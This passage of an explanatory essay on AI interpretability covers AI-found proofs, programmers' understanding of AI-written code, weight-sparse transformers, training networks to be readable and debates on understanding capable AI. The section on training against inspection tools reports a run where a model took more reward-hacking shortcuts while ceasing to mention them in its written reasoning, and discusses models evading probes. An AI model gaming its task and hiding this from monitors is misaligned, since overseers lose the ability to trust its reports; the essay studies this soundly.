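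Its main step can be described in terms of people and jobs. Suppose there are N people, N jobs and a much smaller number D of skills. One table lists the skills each person has, another lists the skills each job needs, and the task is to count the matching skills for chosen person-job pairs. Theorists had long known how to translate 3SUM and the shortest-paths problem into problems of this kind. They did so to show that these counting problems were hard, but the same translations turn any fast method for solving them into a fast algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths.

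If there are N²/√D chosen pairs, counting them one by one takes about N² × √D operations, and filling in the whole table of N² pairs takes a little over N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063, which is less than the number of pairs in the table. It does so by reusing intermediate results. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, reduced the trick to an identity in school algebra. To calculate p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, one can add up six products:

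(x₁ + p₁)(y₁ + q₁) + (x₂ − p₁)y₁

(x₁ + p₂)(y₂ + q₂) + (x₂ − p₂)y₂

x₁(y₃ − q₁ − q₂) + x₂y₃

and then subtract a seventh, (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). Take p₁ = 2, p₂ = 3, q₁ = 4 and q₂ = 1, and let every x and y be 1. The three lines come to 14, 6 and −3, which add up to 17. Subtracting 2 × 3 leaves 11, and this is indeed 2 × 4 + 3 × 1.

The rule replaces two multiplications with seven, but six of them can be reused. The x's and y's cancel out, so they can take any values, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of the first six products also helps to calculate many other entries of the table, at least 81 in their proof. The seventh product is used for only one entry, so the algorithm can skip it for every pair that nobody asked about. When there are more than two skills, the algorithm applies the rule repeatedly, halving the number of skills each time.

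Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. They now say this one works because the wanted entries share most of the products they need, which is not true of most fast methods for multiplying tables. The identity comes from a 1981 paper by Arnold Schönhage, and Don Coppersmith used it in 1982 to multiply tables quickly.

The two theorists also replaced one of Claude's steps with translations that theorists already knew, and extended the algorithm to answer questions that arrive one at a time. They left slightly faster versions out of the paper because these were much more complicated. In Flint's terms, Claude did the construction and the two theorists did the factorization, dividing the result into simpler pieces. Claude also helped them write the paper and check details. Karingula and Lovett likewise used a large group of AI agents to look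 for simplifications, so AI can make these proofs easier to understand as well as produce them.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams do not know whether other identities could work in the same way. They also do not know whether a computer can tell in substantially fewer than n² steps if any three of n points lie on a line. Theorists had attributed the lack of progress on that problem to the supposed hardness of 3SUM, but that explanation no longer holds.

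### What mathematicians have understood so far

A person can check every step of a proof without knowing why it works. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 on a difficult handwritten proof. He checked all of it and began presenting the details to his adviser, who stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof. He says he gave up on fully understanding some other famous proofs, all written by people.

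In reports from autumn 2026, experts also described needing time to digest AI proofs. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof that settled a question he had left open in 2016. He presumed it was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. He could already see that it started where his own paper had stopped and got past the limits of his method. Aaronson (2026) responded to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by saying that theorists were still struggling to digest the earlier results.

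Using a proof's ideas to prove something new is a stricter test of understanding than following the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents results from August, lists five later papers by mathematicians in a footnote. So far, then, mathematicians are doing better than Krenn fears physicists will. But a few well-studied results are weak evidence about the hundreds that OpenAI released in one evening.

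Some mathematicians want to make understanding an obligation. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, an advisory group that received more than 600 replies from mathematicians, starts from the old norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument. It sets separate rules for papers "not yet understood by anybody", under which AI companies should formalise the proofs as far as possible, publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning, and help to pay for the work of understanding the proofs without directing it. AHM (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, went further, denying that the October release advances mathematics and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The denial goes too far if mathematics includes knowing which statements are true, but the association has a point that the contents of the 722 manuscripts are not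 yet part of what mathematicians know.

None of this work explains how the models found the proofs. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs. Even the full 16 million tokens behind the 3SUM result would show only what Claude tried, not what in its weights led it to use an identity from 1981. Mathematicians can accept this, since they seldom know where their colleagues' ideas come from either, and a proof is valid whoever wrote it. The missing explanation matters more to people who need to predict what a model will do. The employee who asked Claude to improve some cryptography got a new algorithm for a famous problem, and even a perfect understanding of that algorithm would not help predict what Claude will do with the next request.

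### Naur on what programmers know

A proof is finished once it is correct, but people keep changing a program for as long as they use it, so someone has to know how to change it. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is this knowledge, which he called a theory, rather than the text of the program. Programmers who have the theory can relate each part of a program to what it deals with in the world, explain why the part is as it is, and see how a new requirement would best fit in.

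Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second took it over to extend it. The second group was competent and had the program's full text, extensive documentation and personal advice from the first group. Yet several of its proposed extensions ignored facilities built into the compiler and added patches that would have spoiled the design. The first group noticed at once and suggested simple solutions. Years later, after other people had taken over, Naur found the original structure still visible but buried under additions that had made it useless.

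Naur concluded that documents cannot fully convey a theory. In his terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He advised against trying to revive a dead program from its text, and thought a new team should usually write a new program.

If Naur is right, a program that an AI writes from a short request, and that nobody studies, is dead from the start. Programmers have always relied on things they did not understand, such as the processor, but somebody understood each of those. A great deal of code now has no human author. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and by early 2026 it put the share at about half. Amodei said in October 2025 that Claude wrote about 90 per cent of the code on many teams at Anthropic. Engineers normally review such code before they use it, so these figures do not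 measure how much code nobody understands.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested the effect on understanding in a randomized trial for Anthropic, published in January 2026 as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who used the programming language Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each engineer had to write two small pieces of code with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

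The engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the engineers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the writing or the error-fixing mostly scored below 40 per cent. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65 per cent or more. These groups had only a few members each, and the engineers chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked good questions may already have been better engineers. The trial also measured only what people learned about a new tool in about an hour, so it doesn't show how well a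 team knows a program after a year.

A 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also supports Naur. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had known for years on average. When they could use AI, they took 19 per cent longer, although they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. One likely reason for the slowdown was that the developers knew a lot about their projects that was not written down, so the AI had no access to it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, and METR's later data suggested a speed-up, though it was hard to measure because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

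In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software development at the University of Victoria in Canada, described a team of her students who had been building a product quickly. After seven or eight weeks, they could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something else. They blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, she found that nobody could say why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is one anecdote about students, but it is very close to what Naur would have predicted.

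The best reply to Naur is that understanding or rewriting a program takes less work with AI than he assumed. A new team can now ask a model about every line of an unfamiliar program at any hour, which is much more help than most programmers leave behind. The model's explanation of why the code was written that way may be invented, as Haiku's explanation of carrying the one was, but people can test many of its answers by running the program. Naur's own remedy, writing the program again, now takes little work too. But somebody still has to know what the program should do, including in odd cases that nobody wrote down, such as a customer who dies between ordering and paying. In an old program, the code may be the only record of those decisions.

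## Training networks to be understandable

Most of the researchers in the earlier sections tried to explain finished networks. Others change the training itself, hoping to get a network that is easier to explain. Flint proposed going further and automating both construction and factorization, since search does only the first. A machine would build a system piece by piece and work out a helpful story for each piece along the way. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a tool for inspecting finished networks can become part of the training objective. Training would then favour networks that pass the inspection.

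For some tasks, language models already do roughly what Flint proposed. Someone who needs to sort numbers can ask a model for a program and read that instead of the model's weights. But nobody has produced a readable program that recognises cats or holds a conversation as well as a trained network does, so for these tasks the network itself would have to become readable.

### Models simple enough to read

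In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, which argued that people making serious decisions should avoid opaque models altogether. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that some American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search for a short list of rules that would do the same job, and the list it found was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

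A search produced this list, but the search considered only lists short enough for a person to read. Rudin thought people too readily assume that such a restriction reduces accuracy. She also pointed out that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, since an explanation that was always right could replace the model.

Her case has held up well for data in tables, where each column means something by itself, such as age or income. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, report that models of the following form still compete with neural networks on such data, especially when there is not much of it:

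prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Each x is one column, and each f is a curve that people can plot to see, for example, how much age adds to a predicted risk. On tabular data, the most accurate models often combine many decision trees. These combinations usually beat neural networks but are harder to read than a single tree.

The approach works much worse for photographs and text. A single pixel provides almost no evidence about whether a photograph contains a cat, so a useful model has to combine many pixels in complicated ways. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can do what a language model does.

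### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to understand by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A weight of zero is the same as no connection, so each neuron had only a few connections, while a neuron in an ordinary network may have thousands. Spreading one concept over many neurons takes many connections, so the researchers expected this to happen less when connections were scarce.

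After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each table, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights from a table containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the table becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next step can still change the zeros, so a connection can come back if its new weight is large enough. The program keeps all the weights at first, then lowers the number it keeps over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

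Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They gave every node (a neuron, or a single number that a layer reads or writes) a switch. Switching a node off froze it at its average value over the training data, so it carried no information about the particular input. In a second round of training, they adjusted only the switches, penalising errors on the task and each node left on. They accepted a circuit when its error was low enough, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

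They did the same with ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. When the researchers removed only the circuit from a sparse model, the model did much worse on the task, so it had no good substitute elsewhere.

### How one model closes a quotation

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the opening and closing marks must match. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.

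Much later in the model, an attention step uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's output from there to the end of the text. With simplified numbers, the calculation for a line that starts with print("hello looks like this:

| Piece of code | Is it a quotation mark? | Which kind? | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (" | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
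| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

copied value = 0.02 × 0 + 0.96 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.96

A positive value raises the score of the double mark. If the text had opened with a single mark, the copied value would have been −0.96, which favours the single one.

This is about as close to a designed program as anyone has found in a language model. A person can say what each part does and why the parts together give the right answer. But the two neurons and the attention step have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

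Another circuit led to a more surprising prediction. In Python, a simple list ends with one square bracket, and a list inside another list ends with two. To tell them apart, the model has to know how many brackets are open, but the circuit calculates an average instead:

estimated depth = number of opening brackets / number of tokens so far

Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to omit the second closing bracket in a long list. They also expected a comment full of unmatched opening brackets to make it close a simple list twice. Both predictions were right, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it came from a small circuit but correctly predicted the whole model's mistakes.

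Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day explaining each by hand. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set.

### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

A procedure that rewards small circuits may find one that the full model doesn't use. In February 2026 Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most cases. Drori then asked the pruning program for a circuit that does something absurd, which is to continue a text with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The full model had no reason to have learned this task, so the program had apparently assembled the circuit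 from parts with other uses. (The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.)

In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", depending on the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences that named one man and one woman. A circuit can then get the right answer from the second name alone, by giving the opposite pronoun. On sentences that named two men or two women, the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

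Drori blames the pruning and does not conclude that sparse training is a bad idea. His version also set the deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. His results therefore do not refute OpenAI's explanation of the quotation marks, but they do show that a small circuit with good scores is weak evidence by itself, and that predictions about the full model, like the one about long lists, are much stronger evidence.

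In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". Then they tested the rule on new text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25 per cent.

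| Model | Nonzero weights whose rule reliably passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best of these models, no short rule passes the test for most of the remaining weights. It is also possible to know when a weight matters without knowing what it contributes.

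### What readable weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. AI chips get their speed by multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once. Scattered zeros break up these blocks, which slows the chip even though multiplying by zero takes no work. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with whole blocks and only about 60 trillion in any other way. During training, the program also has to calculate changes for the weights that are currently zero, to determine which of them should become nonzero again.

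Better programming could make sparse models more efficient, but the researchers think they can never become as efficient as ordinary ones. Leo Gao called this inefficiency a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He also regards having to train a new model as a drawback, which the researchers accept to get clean circuits.

The models are also small. Encouragingly, a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicted code better and had simpler circuits. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest ordinary networks. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge.

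OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes two ways to get readable models with less computation: extracting sparse circuits from existing models and finding more efficient training methods. Gao and colleagues began work on the first by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple formulas to translate activity between them. They changed the number that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, then translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect.

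It may be possible to train a readable model by limiting how many neurons are active at once and leaving the weights dense, which takes far less computation than training with sparse weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active for any token. Another model then read short descriptions of the neurons and had to pick out the texts that activated them. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In these experiments, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 worsened the predictions about as much as making the layers 2.3 times as wide improved them. The method does not simplify attention. It is also unclear how much a large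 model would gain, since Tigges and colleagues got 95 per cent on a somewhat similar test with the ordinary neurons of a much larger model.

Seet and colleagues suggest changing the hardware. They argue that today's chips make it easy to connect everything to everything else, which encourages networks whose functions are spread out. If communication between distant parts were slow and each part could do more by itself, designers would have to keep each function in one place, where people could find it. They compare several kinds of hardware that might work this way, including chemical reactions and molecule-sized mechanical parts, but do not build or test any. The most promising kinds do not yet exist in a practical form.

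The argument also has a problem that Seet and colleagues partly acknowledge. Brains are much more local than graphics chips, yet people still find them very hard to understand, which Seet and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar functions that nerve cells compute. Thompson's evolved circuit was also hard to understand, even though its cells could connect only to their neighbours. Knowing where a function is can help only if people can also describe the function.

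### Choosing what a network learns

The company Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares ordinary training to selective breeding and the company's plan, "intentional design", to genetic engineering. Gradient descent would still change the weights, but people or another AI system would examine what the network was about to learn from each example and decide which parts to keep.

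Suppose a model trains on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate. It gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate. A program can use a sparse autoencoder to estimate how much a training example would strengthen each of the autoencoder's features. In Goodfire's example, the strengthened features include mathematics and pirate talk, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". An ordinary training step makes all of these changes together. Goodfire would like to tell the model in plain English to stop talking like a pirate, and have a program use that request to choose which changes to make.

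Goodfire says the obvious method, removing the pirate part from each change to the weights, fails because the examples still reward pirate talk, so the network learns to represent it another way. The company says it has algorithms that avoid this by "not fighting backprop", meaning they do not work against what the training data reward. (Backprop, short for backpropagation, is the calculation gradient descent uses to work out how to change each weight.) So far, the algorithms can shape fairly simple behaviour and rewire small circuits.

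Goodfire's approach is close to what Hubinger suggested, and it depends on tools that interpret networks correctly. Sparse autoencoders can produce sensible labels even for networks that have learned nothing, so a program that relies on them might keep or discard the wrong changes. The approach also provides a practical test of interpretability. If a label is right, blocking the change it describes should stop the model from learning that behaviour without affecting what else it learns.

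### When training changes only what people read

Many researchers worry that training a network to score well on an inspection tool will change the tool's readings without changing the network's behaviour. Flint had a related doubt about searching for a system and its story together. Such a search has to score whether the story is true. If it can only score how convincing people find the story, it may settle on one that is convincing but false.

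Google saw something like this happen by accident. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text to check what a model is doing. In one small training run, not part of any released model, a penalty for scoring well without properly doing the task also applied to the written reasoning. The results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

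During this run, terms about such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts grew as much as the signs did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

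In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them. It is less clear whether the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway.

Written reasoning is only an analogy for a network's internal structure, because it is something the model produces, while internal activity is the computation itself. A model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning and still take it, just as Haiku could describe carrying the one while adding in a different way. But if training removes an internal pattern that the model needs for a shortcut, the model can no longer take the shortcut in the same way.

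A network may be able to represent the same information in more than one form. Claude, for example, had more than one internal representation of the fact that a passage was in Spanish. If training penalised the form that a tool can detect, the model could come to rely on one that the tool misses.

How serious this is depends on what the training penalises. OpenAI's sparse training limits the number of connections, whatever their purpose. Hiding a shortcut would not help a network meet that limit, and might use up connections it needs for something else. A penalty on signs of dishonesty is riskier, because a network can avoid it either by being honest or by being dishonest without showing those signs.

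Goodfire accepts that simple versions of its approach have this problem, but says that fairly small changes have solved it in its experiments. To make a model invent fewer facts, its researchers used a probe that detects invented facts from a model's internal activity. They applied the probe to a copy of the model whose weights stayed fixed, while the copy processed what the model in training had written. The model in training could therefore improve its score only by writing something different, and changing only its internal activity would not help. Goodfire reports that the model invented fewer facts, and that the probe still worked on it after billions of tokens of training.

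This is encouraging, but the model could in principle still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy does not recognise as false. People can also check the probe's output about facts against evidence outside the model, but there may be no such evidence about a hidden goal.

Amodei had wanted to keep interpretability as an independent test of finished models, but using a tool in training makes it less independent. Goodfire suggests using fast tools for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing, which is sensible as long as the two sets fail in different ways. The company admits that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent things. If training pushed a network towards representations that break this assumption, both sets of tools could miss the same things.

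## Arguments over whether highly capable AI can be understood at all

Researchers can only examine networks that exist, but some people argue from general principles about all highly capable AI, including systems nobody has built. Some of them conclude that people will never understand such systems. Others expect that people and machines will come to share many concepts, or that scientists will find laws for networks as they did for gases. If neither happens, people may have to rely on other machines to explain these systems.

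### Whether a capable network has a short description

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand this code. After training, however, the network has millions of weights, and nobody they know feels able to grasp how it works.

One argument concerns compressibility, or whether a few rules can capture a skill. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have written books about Go for a very long time without finding anything similar. Any short book of rules for playing Go well leaves out others that matter a great deal.

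A network that handles the everyday world has the same problem, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from anything simpler. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. A system that knows this much about thousands of kinds of object has to store all of it. When engineers tried to shrink networks that sort photographs, they could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the smaller versions. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, people should try to understand a network's objective, architecture and learning rule rather than the resulting weights.

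Those who argue that highly capable AI knows too much to be understood are surely right that broad knowledge takes up a lot of room. But they are asking for a description that works as well as the network itself, which someone would need only to replace the network. Someone who wants to know whether a model will reveal a password needs a much less complete description. A network may also use a short method to handle a long list of facts.

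A network's size alone does not determine whether it can be understood. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, describe a network of 5,000 neurons whose activity can be tracked with only six numbers. The example is artificial, because the network's connections force its activity to be this simple. Ordinary training sometimes simplifies networks too. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a network's internal complexity typically falls when it stops memorising its examples and starts to generalise, as the network that adds modulo 113 did.

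Lillicrap and Kording leave the question open. They write that people may eventually understand such networks, that someone may prove this impossible, or that superhuman AI may understand them when people cannot.

### Computational irreducibility

Even a very short description of a system may not help much in predicting its behavior. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems with simple, fully known rules are unpredictable in practice, because the quickest way to find out what they will do is to run every step. He calls this computational irreducibility.

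His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

new value = left XOR (own OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of the two values is 1, and XOR gives 1 if they differ. A row with a single 1 in the middle develops like this:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
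| 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |

The middle column starts 1, 1, 0, 1 and soon looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether anyone can find, for example, its millionth digit without doing roughly a million steps of work.

In 2024 he applied the idea to neural networks. He suggested that training builds a network from whatever bits of irreducible computation happen to fit, much as someone might build a wall from rough stones instead of bricks. If so, there may be no explanation of how a particular network works beyond the fact that its pieces fit together.

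Irreducibility hardly matters for a single prompt, since running the model is quick. The difficulty is with the enormous number of prompts that nobody has run, but irreducibility is less of an obstacle there than it sounds, because we can know some things about an irreducible system without running it. In Rule 30, a 1 can spread by at most one cell per step, so after 1,000 steps every cell more than 1,000 places from the starting point must still be 0. Wolfram himself says that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, and that science consists largely of finding them.

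Guaranteeing that a model will never reveal a password is more like proving this limit on spreading than like computing the millionth digit of the middle column. But nobody has shown that large language models have such limits, or that they are irreducible in Wolfram's sense. The addition network, at least, uses a method that people can write down in a few lines.

### Concepts that people do not have

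Evan Hubinger described a different worry in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post that gave his own interpretation of Olah's views after long discussions with him. Very simple models are easy to understand. Olah suspected that slightly bigger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. More capable models then become clearer again. Olah had found InceptionV1 easier to understand than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image network. He guessed that this improvement would continue until models reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would remain crisp but become alien to us.

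In Cammarata's later work on image networks, nearly all the neurons of an improved InceptionV1 were readable, which fits the part of the conjecture about models below human level. The best evidence about models above that level comes from chess. Some human concepts became harder to find in AlphaZero as it got stronger, but grandmasters could apparently learn some of its unfamiliar ideas from puzzles. So people may be able to learn concepts they don't yet have. However, the researchers had kept only ideas that a weaker network could learn quickly, and there may be many others that nobody can teach.

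Hubinger thought that readability might not fall at all if the reader were a person with AI assistance. Olah, who was hopeful, imagined translating a network into code that people could read, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The kernel has tens of millions of lines, far more than any one programmer knows, so programmers know it collectively, as engineers know a processor.

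Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI is "grown, not crafted". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* adds that AI therefore violates many assumptions people usually make about human inventions.

The premise is correct, but a system that was grown can still be understood, as the addition network was. Its makers just have to study it separately afterwards to understand it, and they may never get round to doing so.

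Lawfare quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence based on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". The prediction rests on claims about timing and about what such a system would do, and it doesn't require that superintelligence be impossible to understand. Someone could consistently think that people could understand a superintelligence after fifty years of study but will not have that long.

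### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

To predict how a gear will affect the rest of a gearbox, one needs to know only the angle to which it has turned, because the jiggling of its individual atoms makes no difference a few centimetres away. So anyone predicting the gearbox, human or not, has good reason to track that angle. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks that most everyday human concepts are like the gear's angle, and that many different kinds of learner will therefore arrive at them. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, a capable network should contain recognisable versions of many of our concepts.

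Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this sort of sharing is certain. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different concepts. Alice's concept is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: to someone who knows the concept, neither part gives any further information about the other.
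- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the concept.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn nothing about the exact motions in one portion from those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's concept is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, anyone who knows Bob's concept has enough information to work out Alice's.

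For example, suppose someone picks one of two coins and flips it 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Tuesday. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the other 10 per cent. Alice's concept is which coin it is. Bob has an odd concept, the number of heads on Monday, but it also meets the mediation condition, because once that number is known, the order of Monday's flips doesn't help to predict Tuesday's. Bob's number will be close to either 900 or 100, so it reveals which coin it is. In general, Bob's concept must contain whatever the two days have in common, and that includes Alice's concept.

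They also proved that no other concepts have this guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of Monday's flips as his concept, or the complete record of Tuesday's, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each record on its own reveals her concept.

The theorem offers limited reassurance about understanding superhuman AI. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural concepts do not always exist. The guarantee also applies in only one direction, just as Bob's number reveals Alice's coin but not the reverse. If our concepts are natural, an AI that explains the same things must have the information in them, but it may also have many concepts that we cannot derive from ours. Finally, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not limit how complicated it is, so the information could be as hard to recover as the text of an encrypted letter without the key.

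### Whether picture models and text models agree

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they improve, even if one network has learned only from pictures and another only from text. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

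They tested it on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from:

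| Pictures to choose from | Shared among the ten nearest | Shared when only the nearest counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

With a small collection, both models may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two vision models, by contrast, kept agreeing with each other as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues also found that the newest language models did not continue the upward trend. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

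Large models' representations can also look similar by chance. These models use more numbers to represent each input, and they have more layers, which gives a researcher who reports the best match between any two layers more chances to find a good one. To correct for this, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and used the similarity that remained as the zero point. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared on measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs. The models' representations still matched to some extent in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart they were.

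*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates relations between inputs from exact distances, but finds agreement on a larger scale too. One of its measures connects all the inputs with links of the shortest possible total length, then compares the links in two models.

In the most recent contribution, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest that much of this disagreement comes from the tests. They point out that finding the ten nearest of 15 million pictures is a much finer test than finding the ten nearest of 1,024. Agreement stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection, as Koepke and colleagues had also found. The shuffling correction has a problem too. In one family of language models, it turned a clear rise with model size into a fall, apparently because of how it handles the best match between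 layers. Shi and colleagues think large-scale convergence is still an open question. They also found that about 88 per cent of the links that two models share only join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the simpler one.

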